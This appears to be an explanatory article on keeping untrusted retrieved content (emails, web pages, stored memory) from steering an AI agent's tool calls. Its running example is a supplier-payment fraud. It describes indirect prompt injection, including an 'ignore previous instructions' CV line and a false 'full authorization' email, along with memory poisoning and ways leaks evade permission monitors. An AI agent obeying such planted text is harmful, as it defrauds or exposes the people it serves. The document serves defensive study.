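# Controlling which retrieved content may influence an AI agent's actions

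## How retrieved text reaches an agent's decisions

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web, sending email, editing files, running commands, and moving money. As it works, it reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as web pages, invoices, messages from strangers, and notes it stored in earlier sessions. Any of this text can change what the agent does next. Often it should, because the agent needs the details on an invoice to pay it. But the people who wrote the text may have no right to direct the agent, and some of them write it for that purpose.

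Controlling retrieved content means deciding which of the things an agent has read may influence a given action. This is difficult because everything the agent reads goes into one long text, and the model produces each next step from all of it.

### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text. Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". An ordinary program around the model, called the host program or harness, carries out the actions. A developer gives the host program tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "make a payment", and gives the model a description of each tool and its arguments (for example, the payee, amount and account number for a payment).

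From there the work goes round in a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The user makes a request. The host program puts it into a prompt, together with the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, and sends the prompt to the model.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
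3. If the model has produced a tool call, the host program runs the tool.
4. The host program appends the call and its result to the prompt.
5. The host program sends the lengthened prompt to the model, which again produces an answer or a call. The loop ends when an answer comes.

One request can lead an agent to make hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, and when the user sends another message, the prompt also includes the earlier conversation and its tool results. So a web page the agent fetched on its second call is still in the input on its fortieth, when the model may be making an unrelated decision.

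This growth is limited because a model can handle only so many tokens (words or fragments of words, encoded as integers) at once. When a Codex conversation gets too long, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, Bolin explains, the model wrote a summary that became the new input. The web page's wording is then gone, but anything the summary kept from the page remains in the input, in the model's own words.

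When a developer's program runs an agent's tools, each tool call is only a request, which the program can inspect before acting on it. But Anthropic also offers versions of web search, web fetching and code execution that run on its own servers. With these, the model can search, read the results and search again before the developer's program receives any response. The developer could still check the final payment in such a system, but Anthropic would have to run any check on what the model reads.

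### One sequence of text

A developer sees a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, but the model receives it as a single string. Bolin gives the roles for the first Codex prompt in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Models learn to treat these roles differently. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent loop in which the software turns the conversation into a string on every pass and feeds it to the model. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running models, calls the component that does this a chat template. According to its *Templates for Chat Models*, the template converts a list of messages into "a single tokenizable string". Marks within the string indicate the roles. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that models of this kind continue a sequence of tokens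 whether or not they have been trained for chat.

That sequence contains the user's request and the results of tool calls, including any document or web page that the agent retrieved. Anthropic's interface puts tool results inside a message with the user role, in blocks of their own type. The text of a stranger's email can therefore have the same role as the user's own instruction, with the block type distinguishing them.

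Messages from other agents also arrive as text. An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with a separate conversation, and receive a report back. According to Anthropic, the host program of its coding agent, Claude Code, scans the report for lines that imitate the start of a new conversational turn and inserts a backslash to break the imitation. It treats imitations of its own control tags in a similar way. These changes stop a report from forging the structure of the conversation. But the program never removes or rewords the subagent's text, so if the subagent copied a sentence from a hostile web page, the sentence reaches the main agent intact.

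Text can also reach an agent through memory, meaning files or records that outlast a session. Claude Code keeps notes that the model writes for itself, and it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index file, whichever is less, into the context at the start of every conversation. Users can also write a file of standing instructions, which arrives as a user message. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". The model usually follows them, but a developer who needs to be certain an action is blocked must do so in code.

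### Instructions inside data

Earlier systems also mixed data with commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to the telephone network, which used to carry its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so someone who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A redesign, standard by the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel. Similarly, an attacker could once type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database engine treat whatever comes from the form as data.

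Nobody has found a way to enforce a separation between data and instructions inside a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal line between the two, so a complete fix may never come. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling it to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model may comply.

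An indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads redirect its behaviour. The attacker does not need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. The instructions do not have to look like commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email from 2025 that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. The claim of authorization was false, but the agent received it in the same text as the user's real request.

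*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for agents that use email, chat, travel and banking tools. It tests whether an agent completes its user's task, and whether instructions planted in the data those tools return make it carry out an attacker's task. Ordinary code checks both by inspecting the simulated inboxes and accounts afterwards. The first version had 629 pairings of user task and attack, and the version described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) has more than 900.

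In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that the effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, while a planted fact may come back weeks later in a conversation that the attacker has no part in. The two overlap in practice, since an attacker can inject an instruction to remember something.

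### Where content comes from and where it takes effect

Some vocabulary makes these cases easier to keep apart. The *source* of a piece of content is the person, organisation or system that produced it. The *channel* is the route by which the content reached the agent, such as the user's prompt, a tool result or a web fetch. A company mailbox is one channel with thousands of sources behind it, among them the chief executive, a regular supplier and anyone else who knows the address. A rule that trusts or distrusts "email" is a rule about the channel, and it treats all of those people alike. (Usage varies. OpenAI uses "source" for any way an attacker has of influencing the system, which covers channels too.)

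A *sink* is a point at which the agent's output takes effect, such as a payment, an email, a file write, or a shell command. A *gate* is trusted code that allows or refuses an action just before it reaches a sink. The host program is the natural place for a gate. In the design that Costa and colleagues propose, the program checks each tool call against a written policy before running the tool, and aborts if the call breaks the policy.

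*Influence* connects a source to a sink. Content influences an action if changing or removing the content could change the action. This relationship is causal, so content can influence an action without being a good reason for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, emphasizes this distinction, noting that a false item in memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

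### Confidentiality and integrity

A policy for the gate can protect two different things. Confidentiality concerns who may learn something. Integrity, in the sense used in computer security, concerns what may affect something. Costa and colleagues express the contrast through the labels a system could attach to data. A confidentiality label can list the people who are allowed to read a document, and an integrity label the people who could have written to it. (How such labels spread as an agent combines documents is a subject of its own.)

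Whether retrieved text is confidential and whether it is trusted vary independently. In one threat model, search results from a corporate database are confidential and trusted, while results from a public web search are neither. An unsolicited email can be untrusted and still contain information that should not leave the company.

Under the confidentiality rule, a tool call may send information out only if every recipient is entitled to read it. Under the integrity rule, a consequential tool call is allowed only if the call and all its arguments derive from trusted content. Costa and colleagues point out that the confidentiality rule alone does not prevent prompt injection, because untrusted text can still have led the model to make the call. It does limit the damage, since the attacker cannot obtain information they are not entitled to read. With the integrity rule alone, confidential data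 might still reach the wrong reader, but only because of trusted content, and Costa and colleagues assume such a disclosure is intentional.

The value of the confidentiality rule depends on the sink. It may stop most of what an attacker would want from an agent that sends email, but it does very little for an agent that pays bills, because a fraudulent payment can lose money without disclosing anything secret.

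An integrity label records who could have shaped the content, not whether the content is true. A stranger may send the correct account number after a trusted colleague mistypes it. Someone still has to decide which of the agent's actions those people should be able to influence.

### The supplier payment

Suppose a company gives a finance assistant, built on the loop above, permission to read the company mailbox and pay suppliers. A member of the finance team asks it to read the new mail and record anything relevant to future payments. One email bears the name of a supplier the company has used for years. According to the email, which includes a new account number, the supplier has changed banks. The model calls the mailbox tool, and the host program appends the email to the context. The model then calls the memory tool to save a short note with the supplier's name and the new account number,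 and the session ends.

Three weeks later, someone in finance asks the assistant to pay that supplier's latest invoice. The host program starts a fresh context and loads the developer's instructions, the stored notes and the request, but not the email. The model looks up the invoice and calls the payment tool, taking the supplier's name from the request, the amount from the invoice and the account number from the note.

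The email in this example could be honest or fraudulent. Suppliers do change banks, and a company whose assistant ignored every such email would eventually send money to a closed account. But fraudsters send the same kind of email, and it need not contain a command to the assistant, unlike the attacks in AgentDojo, which state the attacker's goal as an instruction. The assistant has also stayed within its permissions throughout, and the payment reveals no secret.

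When the payment call reaches the gate, the account number has come through the memory channel, in a note the assistant wrote three weeks earlier. Its source is still whoever sent the email, but the note contains only a name and the number and doesn't record who sent them. Should the sender be able to decide where the company's money goes? What information about the number would the gate need to make the right decision?

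## Why access control, output filtering and logging leave the question open

A company that runs the finance assistant probably has three kinds of control around it already. Access control determines what the assistant may read and which tools it may call. Output filtering examines the text and actions it produces, and often the text it reads, for anything that looks unacceptable. Logging keeps a record of what it did. All of these can work perfectly while the company pays a fraudster. The argument runs as follows:

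1. Access control decides who may read or call what. It does not govern how a program uses content after reading it.
2. Output filtering decides whether a result looks acceptable, and a fraudster's account number looks like any other account number.
3. Logging records what happened. A record neither permits nor refuses anything.
4. Whether a source may determine a decision depends on permission from someone entitled to give it. None of these controls, as companies usually build them, looks up that permission.

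A company with access control, output filtering and logging still has to decide whether the sender of an email may change where the company's money goes. Some better versions of these controls come close to settling that question.

### Readable, relevant, true and authorised

*Authority* is permission for a source to determine a particular decision, such as the recipient of a payment. Content is authorised for a decision if its source has that permission. It is easy to confuse this with three other properties: whether the agent may read the content, whether the content bears on the task, and whether it is true. The four come apart when the decision is which account a supplier's money goes to:

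| Content | Readable | Relevant | True | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's email with a "new" account number | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A stranger's email that happens to give the supplier's real new number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An entry by the employee in charge of supplier records, with one digit mistyped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same employee's correct entry, in a system closed to the assistant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
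| The canteen menu | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Relevance is perhaps the easiest to mistake for authority, because an agent has to act on relevant content to be useful. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical assistant with permission to send a report to its user's contact at a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant, but the directory helps the assistant choose a recipient the user has already permitted, while copying in Bob would be an additional disclosure that needs its own permission.

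Restricting the form of an answer doesn't help either. Suppose a workflow asks a source whether a draft may leave the organisation, and accepts only "yes" or "no". Zhou and Zhang point out that a "yes" can still release confidential data. Someone must still have given the source the authority to approve releases.

Checking whether a statement is true also takes different evidence from checking whether its source has the authority to make it. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studied agents that choose between competing software packages by reading the publishers' own descriptions. In the attack, one publisher adds a false sentence about a rival's package, for instance that development has stopped. The sentence contains no instruction, and the publisher posts it under its own name. In the main undefended test, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 pairs, although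 success on thirteen further agents ranged from none to almost all. Checking whether development has really stopped would require knowledge of the maintainers' plans, whereas a registry lookup is enough to check whether the publisher owns the package it is describing.

A system can therefore sometimes check whether content came from someone with the authority to supply it, even when it can't check whether the content is true. An authority check won't catch errors like the mistyped entry in the table, so a company that pays whatever account the authorized employee enters will sometimes pay the wrong one.

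### The payment with every control working

Suppose the email about the supplier's new bank was fraudulent.

Access control for agents typically limits which actions an agent can take on which resources. In *AC4A* (2026), for example, a permission pairs a resource with an action, usually read, write or create. The finance assistant would have permission to read the mailbox, write notes, read invoices and create payments. It takes only those actions, so every check passes.

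Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control restricts the release of information from a file but doesn't control what a program does with the information after reading it. A company could give access only to programs that handle the information properly, but it would need another way to identify them. Their main concern was secrets leaking out, but they also note that integrity is the reverse problem of stopping information from flowing in from inappropriate sources.

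Stricter identity checks don't expose the fraud, because the assistant is who it claims to be. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud detection in agent payments, points out that in agent payments generally, the party using the credential is the one that received it, so identity signals don't separate legitimate payments from fraudulent ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the question of who may access data "necessary and not sufficient" once a system can act, and defines an agent's authority as the combination of its rights to data, inference, tools and actions. But these are all the agent's rights, and the definition doesn't include any rights of the person whose email supplied the account number.

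The output filter has little reason to block the payment call, which names a real supplier, gives the amount on a real invoice, contains a valid account number and discloses no secret. A filter that searched incoming mail for commands would do no better, since the email only states that the supplier has changed banks. *Agentic Commerce Bench* used garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, as a baseline. Garak detected the jailbreak that the benchmark supplied but did not flag payment evasion, which is outside its scope.

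Checking that a payment is well formed has a similar limit. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a demand for payment. In a local test, a client accepted a demand whose amount and payee an attacker had chosen, and passed it to the step that creates the payment without verifying where it came from. The test doesn't show that an attacker could insert such a demand into a properly encrypted connection, but the patched version does authenticate the demand before creating the payment.

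The log correctly records the mailbox call, the note, and the payment three weeks later, with every argument in full. That record will help whoever investigates the loss, but by then the money has already gone.

### Narrower permissions

A security engineer might say that the company gave the assistant too much power, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would probably agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice that a model which processes email from outsiders should have no access to privileged tools. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the centre also wants models to have no more privileges than the people interacting with them. An assistant that reads strangers' email would then have only a stranger's privileges, so it couldn't pay the company's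 bills.

This is good advice, and it defeats any attack that needs a single agent both to read the message and to make the payment. But the supplier fraud could still work if the company split the assistant into one agent that reads mail and writes notes and another that reads the notes and pays invoices, because the fraudster's account number would travel in the note. Blocking the notes too would protect the paying agent from the fraudster, but it would also miss a supplier's genuine change of bank.

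Restricting the payments themselves works better. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses real cases in which agents sent large sums to the wrong party. A gate can compare a payment with a cap or a list of permitted recipients, and this check does not depend on how someone persuaded the agent or whether the agent just made a mistake. A list of approved supplier accounts would block the fraudulent payment.

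The fraud would fail if payments could go only to accounts on an approved list, because the person who maintains the list, not the sender of the email, chooses the account. But when a supplier really does change banks, someone must update the list. If the assistant drafts the update from its notes and a busy employee approves it, the fraudster's number gets onto the list with proper approval. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proves that an agent cannot change its own permissions in a design where it drafts policies and a human approves them. The paper also says that the proof "asserts nothing about influence", since the agent can still write the text that the human approves.

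Approving individual payments in advance also doesn't prevent an agent from making an outdated one. In *ActWithin* (2026), a payer signs a set of permitted payments before the agent starts work, and a trusted execution point checks signatures and quotas. An attacker with complete control of the agent cannot alter a signed payment but can choose any payment in the set, and the automatic checks have no information about which revision of the business plan is current. If the payer had signed payments to both the old account and the new one, the agent could use either.

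*A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework, describes an attack similar to the supplier fraud, in which a hidden instruction in an invoice replaces the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. It suggests making the assistant read-only, which prevents the loss but also rules out automatic payment. It also suggests having a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. This checks the value that the attack changes, but the person still needs to know who supplied it.

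### DelegateGuard and the limit of permissions

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) develops a strict version of narrow permissions and shows where it stops helping. The paper studies an agent that hands subtasks to other agents, any of which may read hostile content and try to send out confidential data.

Each agent holds a capability, an unforgeable token bound to a grant. The grant specifies the holder, a purpose, the labels of the data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the sinks it may use, and how many further levels of delegation it may create. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one, and revoking a grant also revokes every grant made from it. Before any data moves, a monitor outside the model checks the proposed action against the grant and refuses it if anything doesn't match. Suppose a contract contains an instruction for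 a formatting agent to send the contract's covenants to an outside web address. The monitor refuses because the agent's grant permits only a reply to the user.

Such a monitor can easily stop an attack that names a forbidden sink. The researchers therefore wrote 26 attacks in six families, and the attacks in four of those families stay within the permissions the agent already has. In these four, the agent disguises its purpose, omits the label on secret data, passes the secret to another agent through shared memory, or sends it through a legitimate sink that outsiders can see. The researchers ran the attacks against DelegateGuard and four baselines: no control, a fixed list of allowed sinks, a monitor that matches data labels to sinks, and an output monitor that blocks any message containing a planted secret.

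| Control | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Label monitor | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard does no better than the fixed list here, but in another test it refused all ten violations, while the list permitted them. Five came from agents whose task the user had cancelled, and five sent the wrong data to a permitted sink.

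All three of its leaks occurred in a code review workflow, where the agent's job is to post a public comment. A compromised agent can put the details of an undisclosed vulnerability in that comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Such a monitor's decision is a function D(h, p, L, o, s, c) of the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of capabilities, but not of the message itself. If D permits a harmless message, it must also permit a secret one with the same six inputs, and anyone who can observe the sink can then read the secret.

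The proof keeps the labels fixed while the message changes, so it assumes that a secret can carry the same labels as a harmless message. This assumption holds in the experiments because the monitor relies on labels that the untrusted agent declares. If the agent could not remove labels, the result would cover only secrets whose labels the grant already permits at that sink. The code review agent would still be a problem, since its job is to discuss the vulnerability.

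In multi-turn conversations with a small open model as the agent, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, all in code review, and the agents completed every legitimate task. But this protection depends on the original grant. When the researchers added one "convenience" sink to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

The theorem concerns leaks, but similar reasoning applies to the supplier payment. DelegateGuard records which channel influenced each action so that auditors can review it, but the monitor does not use this record when deciding. Two payment calls with the same six inputs would get the same decision, even if one account number came from the supplier register and the other from a stranger's email. The monitor could distinguish them only if the labels recorded the source.

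### Better filters

A good enough filter might recognise the fraudulent supplier email, since filters do catch known patterns. Sabelfeld and Myers said the same of antivirus software, but added that it offers limited protection against new attacks. OpenAI reports that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed prompt injections, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The NCSC tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. The supplier email is even harder to detect because it contains only a false claim, and one screening system refused none of 360 false memories in a test. Training the agent's own model to weigh its sources might help, but would leave the decision with the model that the email is meant to mislead.

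If the filter could check with the supplier's bank who holds the account, it would catch the fraud. But the company would then be relying on the bank as a source entitled to settle that question, and the wording of the email would no longer matter.

Filters that judge content by type struggle instead when a permitted value and a forbidden one are of the same type, as two account numbers for the same supplier would be. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gave agents pairs of values of the same class and shape, where the policy permitted the use of one and forbade the use of the other. Review by class usually withheld the forbidden value, but it never did so while also letting the permitted one through.

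### Checking a message against the records behind it

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows how private information can get past a filter that sees only outgoing text. In its example, an assistant working for Jane has Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his former wife, Emily, wants. Emily uses no prompt injection. In one attack, she creates a shared page and invites the assistant to add its professional notes, and the assistant describes Mark's condition in its own words. A filter that searches for sensitive strings can miss the paraphrase.

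Another attack works without the assistant writing any sensitive information. Emily fills a page with true and invented entries about Mark and asks the assistant to tidy it by deleting whatever doesn't match the records. The assistant removes the inventions, so Emily learns that the remaining entries are true. A checker without access to the records would find nothing wrong with the assistant's output. In a third attack, Emily makes her request by email and reads the answer on a shared page.

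FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, is code that runs when the agent calls a tool. It tracks which protected records the agent has read, including those used to produce any summary. Before the agent sends text to an unfamiliar recipient, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed text, and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation in which Emily presented her request as routine work. Because it has the records, it can detect a paraphrase or detect that the surviving entries are the genuine ones.

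The researchers compared FlowSeal with several defences, including a firewall that checks outgoing messages and a prompt that tells the agent to follow a fixed consent procedure. The leak figures are percentages of sensitive items:

| Test | Consent prompt | Output firewall | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared notes leaked | 52.2 | 62.2 | 0.5 |
| Selective deletion leaked | 75.6 | 54.2 | 2.3 |
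| Split channels leaked | 43.8 | 63.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7 | 25.1 | 72.4 |

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from giving the checker the records, because the researchers did not test FlowSeal with a checker that saw only the outgoing text, and the output firewall differs from FlowSeal in other ways. The checker and the code that intercepts tool calls both clearly matter, since leaks in the shared-notes attack rose to 28.4% without the code and to 24.9% when the checker approved everything. FlowSeal's formal guarantee depends on the checker, which can miss a sensitive value rephrased inside a longer sentence. FlowSeal also errs towards withholding information. When the owner of the records was willing to consent to a disclosure, it delivered 32.7% of the items, while the other defences in that test delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%.

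A payment filter built this way would receive the supplier register along with the payment call, so it could detect a changed account number, which a filter that receives only the call could not. But a legitimate change of bank would produce the same mismatch. FlowSeal can resolve a blocked disclosure because each record has an owner whose consent it can request. The payment filter would similarly need to request consent from someone entitled to change the supplier's account.

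### Logs read in real time

A log can prevent losses if it is read quickly enough. For example, a monitoring program could read entries as they arrive and hold any payment to a new account until an employee has telephoned the supplier. Many companies would be wise to do this. But the program then controls payments as well as monitoring them, so it needs a rule for which ones to release. A rule based only on whether the account is new cannot distinguish fraudulent payments to new accounts from honest ones.

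Many logs would give the monitor little more information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording that an action took place and recording enough to reconstruct it. For example, a log may show that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data returned. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) finds that research agents' logs contain the queries, the retrieved papers and the executed code, but not how the evidence led to a claim. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that if a system didn't record provenance at the time, an auditor can only guess which retrieved record caused an action.

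The supplier payment is fairly easy to trace. If the log includes the text of every email, a search for the account number will find the message it came from. The search would be less useful if the assistant had combined and reworded several messages. Proving that an email influenced the assistant also takes more than a match, such as a way to re-run the session without that email. Even after finding the right email, the employee holding the payment still has to find out whether its sender may change the supplier's account, which the log does not record.

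## Provenance tags and how they spread

The gate has to check where an account number came from before a payment goes out, so a record of its origin has to travel with the number. Trusted code attaches this kind of record, called a *provenance tag*, to a piece of content to identify its source and channel. A policy then derives an *integrity label*, or grade of trust, from the tag. For the supplier's email, the tag might be "company mailbox, sender not authenticated" and the label "untrusted".

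### Who writes a tag and what it covers

The host program or the tool should write the tags, using facts that a sender can't change by rewording the message, such as which tool fetched the content, the address it came from, and whether the mail system authenticated the sender. The supplier's name at the top of an email, the signature and the logo are part of the content, so they shouldn't determine the tag. If the assistant's model wrote the tags after reading the mail, a fraudster could begin an email with "From the finance director" and the model might copy that into the tag.

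In the design by Costa and colleagues, tools return structured data with a metadata field, and a developer can label the whole result, each field separately, or something in between. The choice matters because one page or inbox can contain text from many people. Suppose the assistant looks for bank details on the supplier's website, where a visitor has posted a different account number in a comment. If the tool labels the whole page as coming from the supplier, the system will trust the visitor's number as much as the supplier's own.

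*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a restaurant listing. The platform supplies the ratings, and each merchant writes its own keywords. A merchant rated 3.9 uses its keywords to claim a platform rating of 4.9, and an agent looking for the highest-rated restaurant orders from it instead of from a rival rated 4.5. The claim wouldn't belong in the keywords even if it were true, because merchants don't set the ratings.

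The PIPES defence screens tool results before the agent's model reads them. For open-ended content such as web pages, ordinary code first divides the result into units, each of which is a complete region from one source: an email, a product review, or a part of a web page that an outsider wrote. The code attaches the best evidence it can find of each unit's source, preferably an authenticated identity. A model then checks the units and is instructed to treat the most specific known producer as the source, rather than the page or inbox around it. Nothing written inside a unit can change its source. A visitor's comment on a web page therefore counts as the visitor's, if the code can find where the comment begins and ends. The web page parser in the tests relied on structural markers in the page and left any text it didn't recognise in one general unit.

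The model flags a unit if its content is not the kind expected in that place or if it conflicts with information from a more trusted source. In the tests, PIPES removed flagged units. An attacking program had ten attempts at each of 195 attacks and could read the defence's reasoning after every failure. Averaged over six sets of tasks, attacks on an agent using Gemma 4 31B succeeded 84.7% of the time without a defence and 2.3% with PIPES, and the agent did slightly better on ordinary tasks with PIPES (92.5%) than without it (90.6%). With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, PIPES reduced attack success from 21.6% to 1.1%.

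It is unclear how much of this came from knowing the sources. In structured fields, nearly all detections came from the check on the kind of content, and a conflict between sources was rarely the only reason for a detection. The supplier's email might pass both checks because the employee had asked for news about payments and PIPES doesn't remove content just because its source has low trust.

### Labels and the join rule

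Once content has a label, a policy needs a rule for labeling anything the assistant makes from it. If the assistant writes a note after reading both the trusted supplier register and an untrusted email, the note needs a label too.

The usual method starts with a set of labels and a partial order on them, written ⊑. The simplest set for integrity has two labels, T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U. The order gives the direction in which content may flow. Trusted content may go anywhere that untrusted content may go, but not the other way round. The *join* of two labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the lowest label that is at or above both of them:

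- ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ and ℓ₂ ⊑ ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂;
- if ℓ₁ ⊑ m and ℓ₂ ⊑ m, then ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊑ m.

So T ⊔ T = T, and any join that includes U is U. A lattice is an ordered set in which every two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound, but this kind of tracking needs only the joins.

A more detailed integrity label can list the people who could have written something, and the join of two such labels is the union of the sets. If A, B and C could write to one document and B, C and D could write to another, content made from both has the label {A, B, C, D}. A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read something, and the join is then the intersection. If the two documents had those same sets of readers, only B and C could read content made from both. A system can also pair an integrity label with a confidentiality label and join each part separately. Content made from an untrusted public web page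 and a trusted secret document is then untrusted and secret.

For a language model, the rule is that the output takes the join of the labels of everything in the input:

label(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

This is conservative because the model's output may depend on only a small part of its input, but the host program can't reliably determine which part. A join also never moves down the order, so adding trusted material can't make an untrusted context trusted again. Sets of writers at least preserve the names. A gate that receives the set {finance clerk, anyone with the company's address} can identify who might have influenced the payment call, but not which of them supplied the account number.

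### The supplier payment, line by line

The basic planner in Costa and colleagues' paper is a nine-line function that applies this rule to the agent loop. It keeps two things between steps, the conversation history and the history's label. Every time a message arrives, with a label of its own, the planner does the following:

- Line 3 retrieves the history and its label.
- Line 4 appends the message to the history.
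- Line 5 replaces the history's label with the join of the old label and the message's label.
- Line 6 checks what type of message it is.
- Line 7 deals with a user message or a tool result, by requesting a query to the model. The query carries the history's new label.
- Line 8 deals with a tool call from the model, by requesting that call. The tool name and every argument get the message's label.
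- Line 9 deals with a final answer, which also keeps its message's label.

Lines 1 and 2 only declare the tools and the function. The loop around the planner carries out these requests. When it queries the model, it labels the response with the join of the labels on everything in the query. If a tool call breaks the policy, the loop aborts. Otherwise, it joins the labels on the call and on any stored data the tool may have read, then applies the joined label to the tool's result and to any stored data the tool may have written.

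The table shows both of the finance assistant's sessions under the integrity rule that a consequential call must be entirely T. In this example, the company considers payments consequential, but not reading mail, saving notes or looking up invoices.

| Message reaching the planner | Message label | History label after line 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request to read the mail | T | T | Line 7 queries the model |
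| Model's call to the mailbox tool | T | T | Line 8 requests the call, and the loop runs it |
| The emails | U | U | Line 7 queries the model |
| Model's call to save the note | U | U | The loop runs it and labels the stored note U |
| *Three weeks later:* the stored notes and the request to pay | U | U | Line 7 queries the model |
| Model's call to look up the invoice | U | U | The loop runs it |
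| The invoice | U | U | Line 7 queries the model |
| Model's call to pay the supplier | U | U | Line 8 requests the call, and the loop aborts |

The planner stops the fraud only if the note kept its label over the three weeks and the host program used that label when loading the notes. Costa and colleagues label the opening system and user messages trusted by default. If the host program put the notes into one of those messages and kept the default, the fraudster's number would be labeled trusted.

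The reason for the refusal is also very broad. Line 8 puts the same U on the payee's name, which the employee typed, and on the account number. The loop would have refused a payment to the old, correct account too, and would do the same for any other supplier as long as the session had loaded that note. (Giving each argument its own label avoids some of this, and needs a different planner.)

### Denning, Biba and the low-water mark

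Dorothy Denning set out the lattice of labels in a 1976 paper on secure information flow. Each label is a class of information, and a program may move data from one class to another only if the second is higher in the order. Because the order is transitive, a series of permitted steps cannot produce a forbidden flow, so a system only needs to check each step.

Kenneth Biba, working at the MITRE Corporation in the same decade, applied ordered levels to integrity. Under his strict policy, a program may not read anything below its own integrity level or write to anything above it. A finance assistant authorized to make payments could then never open an email from outside. His more permissive low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but the program's level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it may no longer write to anything above that level.

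Line 5 of the planner is Biba's low-water-mark rule, applied to the conversation history instead of a program. The label rises rather than falls because the order used here has U at the top, where Biba put trusted data. Biba's rule has the same weakness as the planner's, because a program that runs for long enough will eventually read something untrustworthy, and the rule never restores its level.

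### Copied values and influenced choices

Suppose the supplier register, which the company trusts, holds two accounts for the supplier. Someone emails the company asking it to use the second one from now on. If the assistant does so, the account number in the payment comes from the register, but the email determines which account gets the money.

An *explicit flow* occurs when a program copies data from one place to another, perhaps after changing it. An *implicit flow* occurs when data affects which step the program takes next. In ordinary code, this usually happens at a branch. For example, a program might pay the second account if the email asks for it and the first account otherwise. A tracker that follows only copied values would label the account number T on both branches.

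The basic planner would catch this case. The model chose the account after reading the email, so its whole response has the label U, regardless of where the digits came from. The join rule covers both kinds of flow inside a single model call because it treats all of the input as having influenced all of the output. Implicit flows can still occur outside the call, through whether the agent used a tool, the order of its calls and whether the loop aborted.

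The property that Costa and colleagues prove for their loop, *explicit secrecy*, reflects this. They state it for secrets and assume a model that always gives the same response to the same input. It requires that if the path the agent followed in one run is applied to a second set of stored data, with the same public contents but different secrets, the resulting public contents are the same. But different secrets might have led the agent down a different path, and the definition doesn't compare paths, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn a limited amount from it. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets.

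### Noninterference

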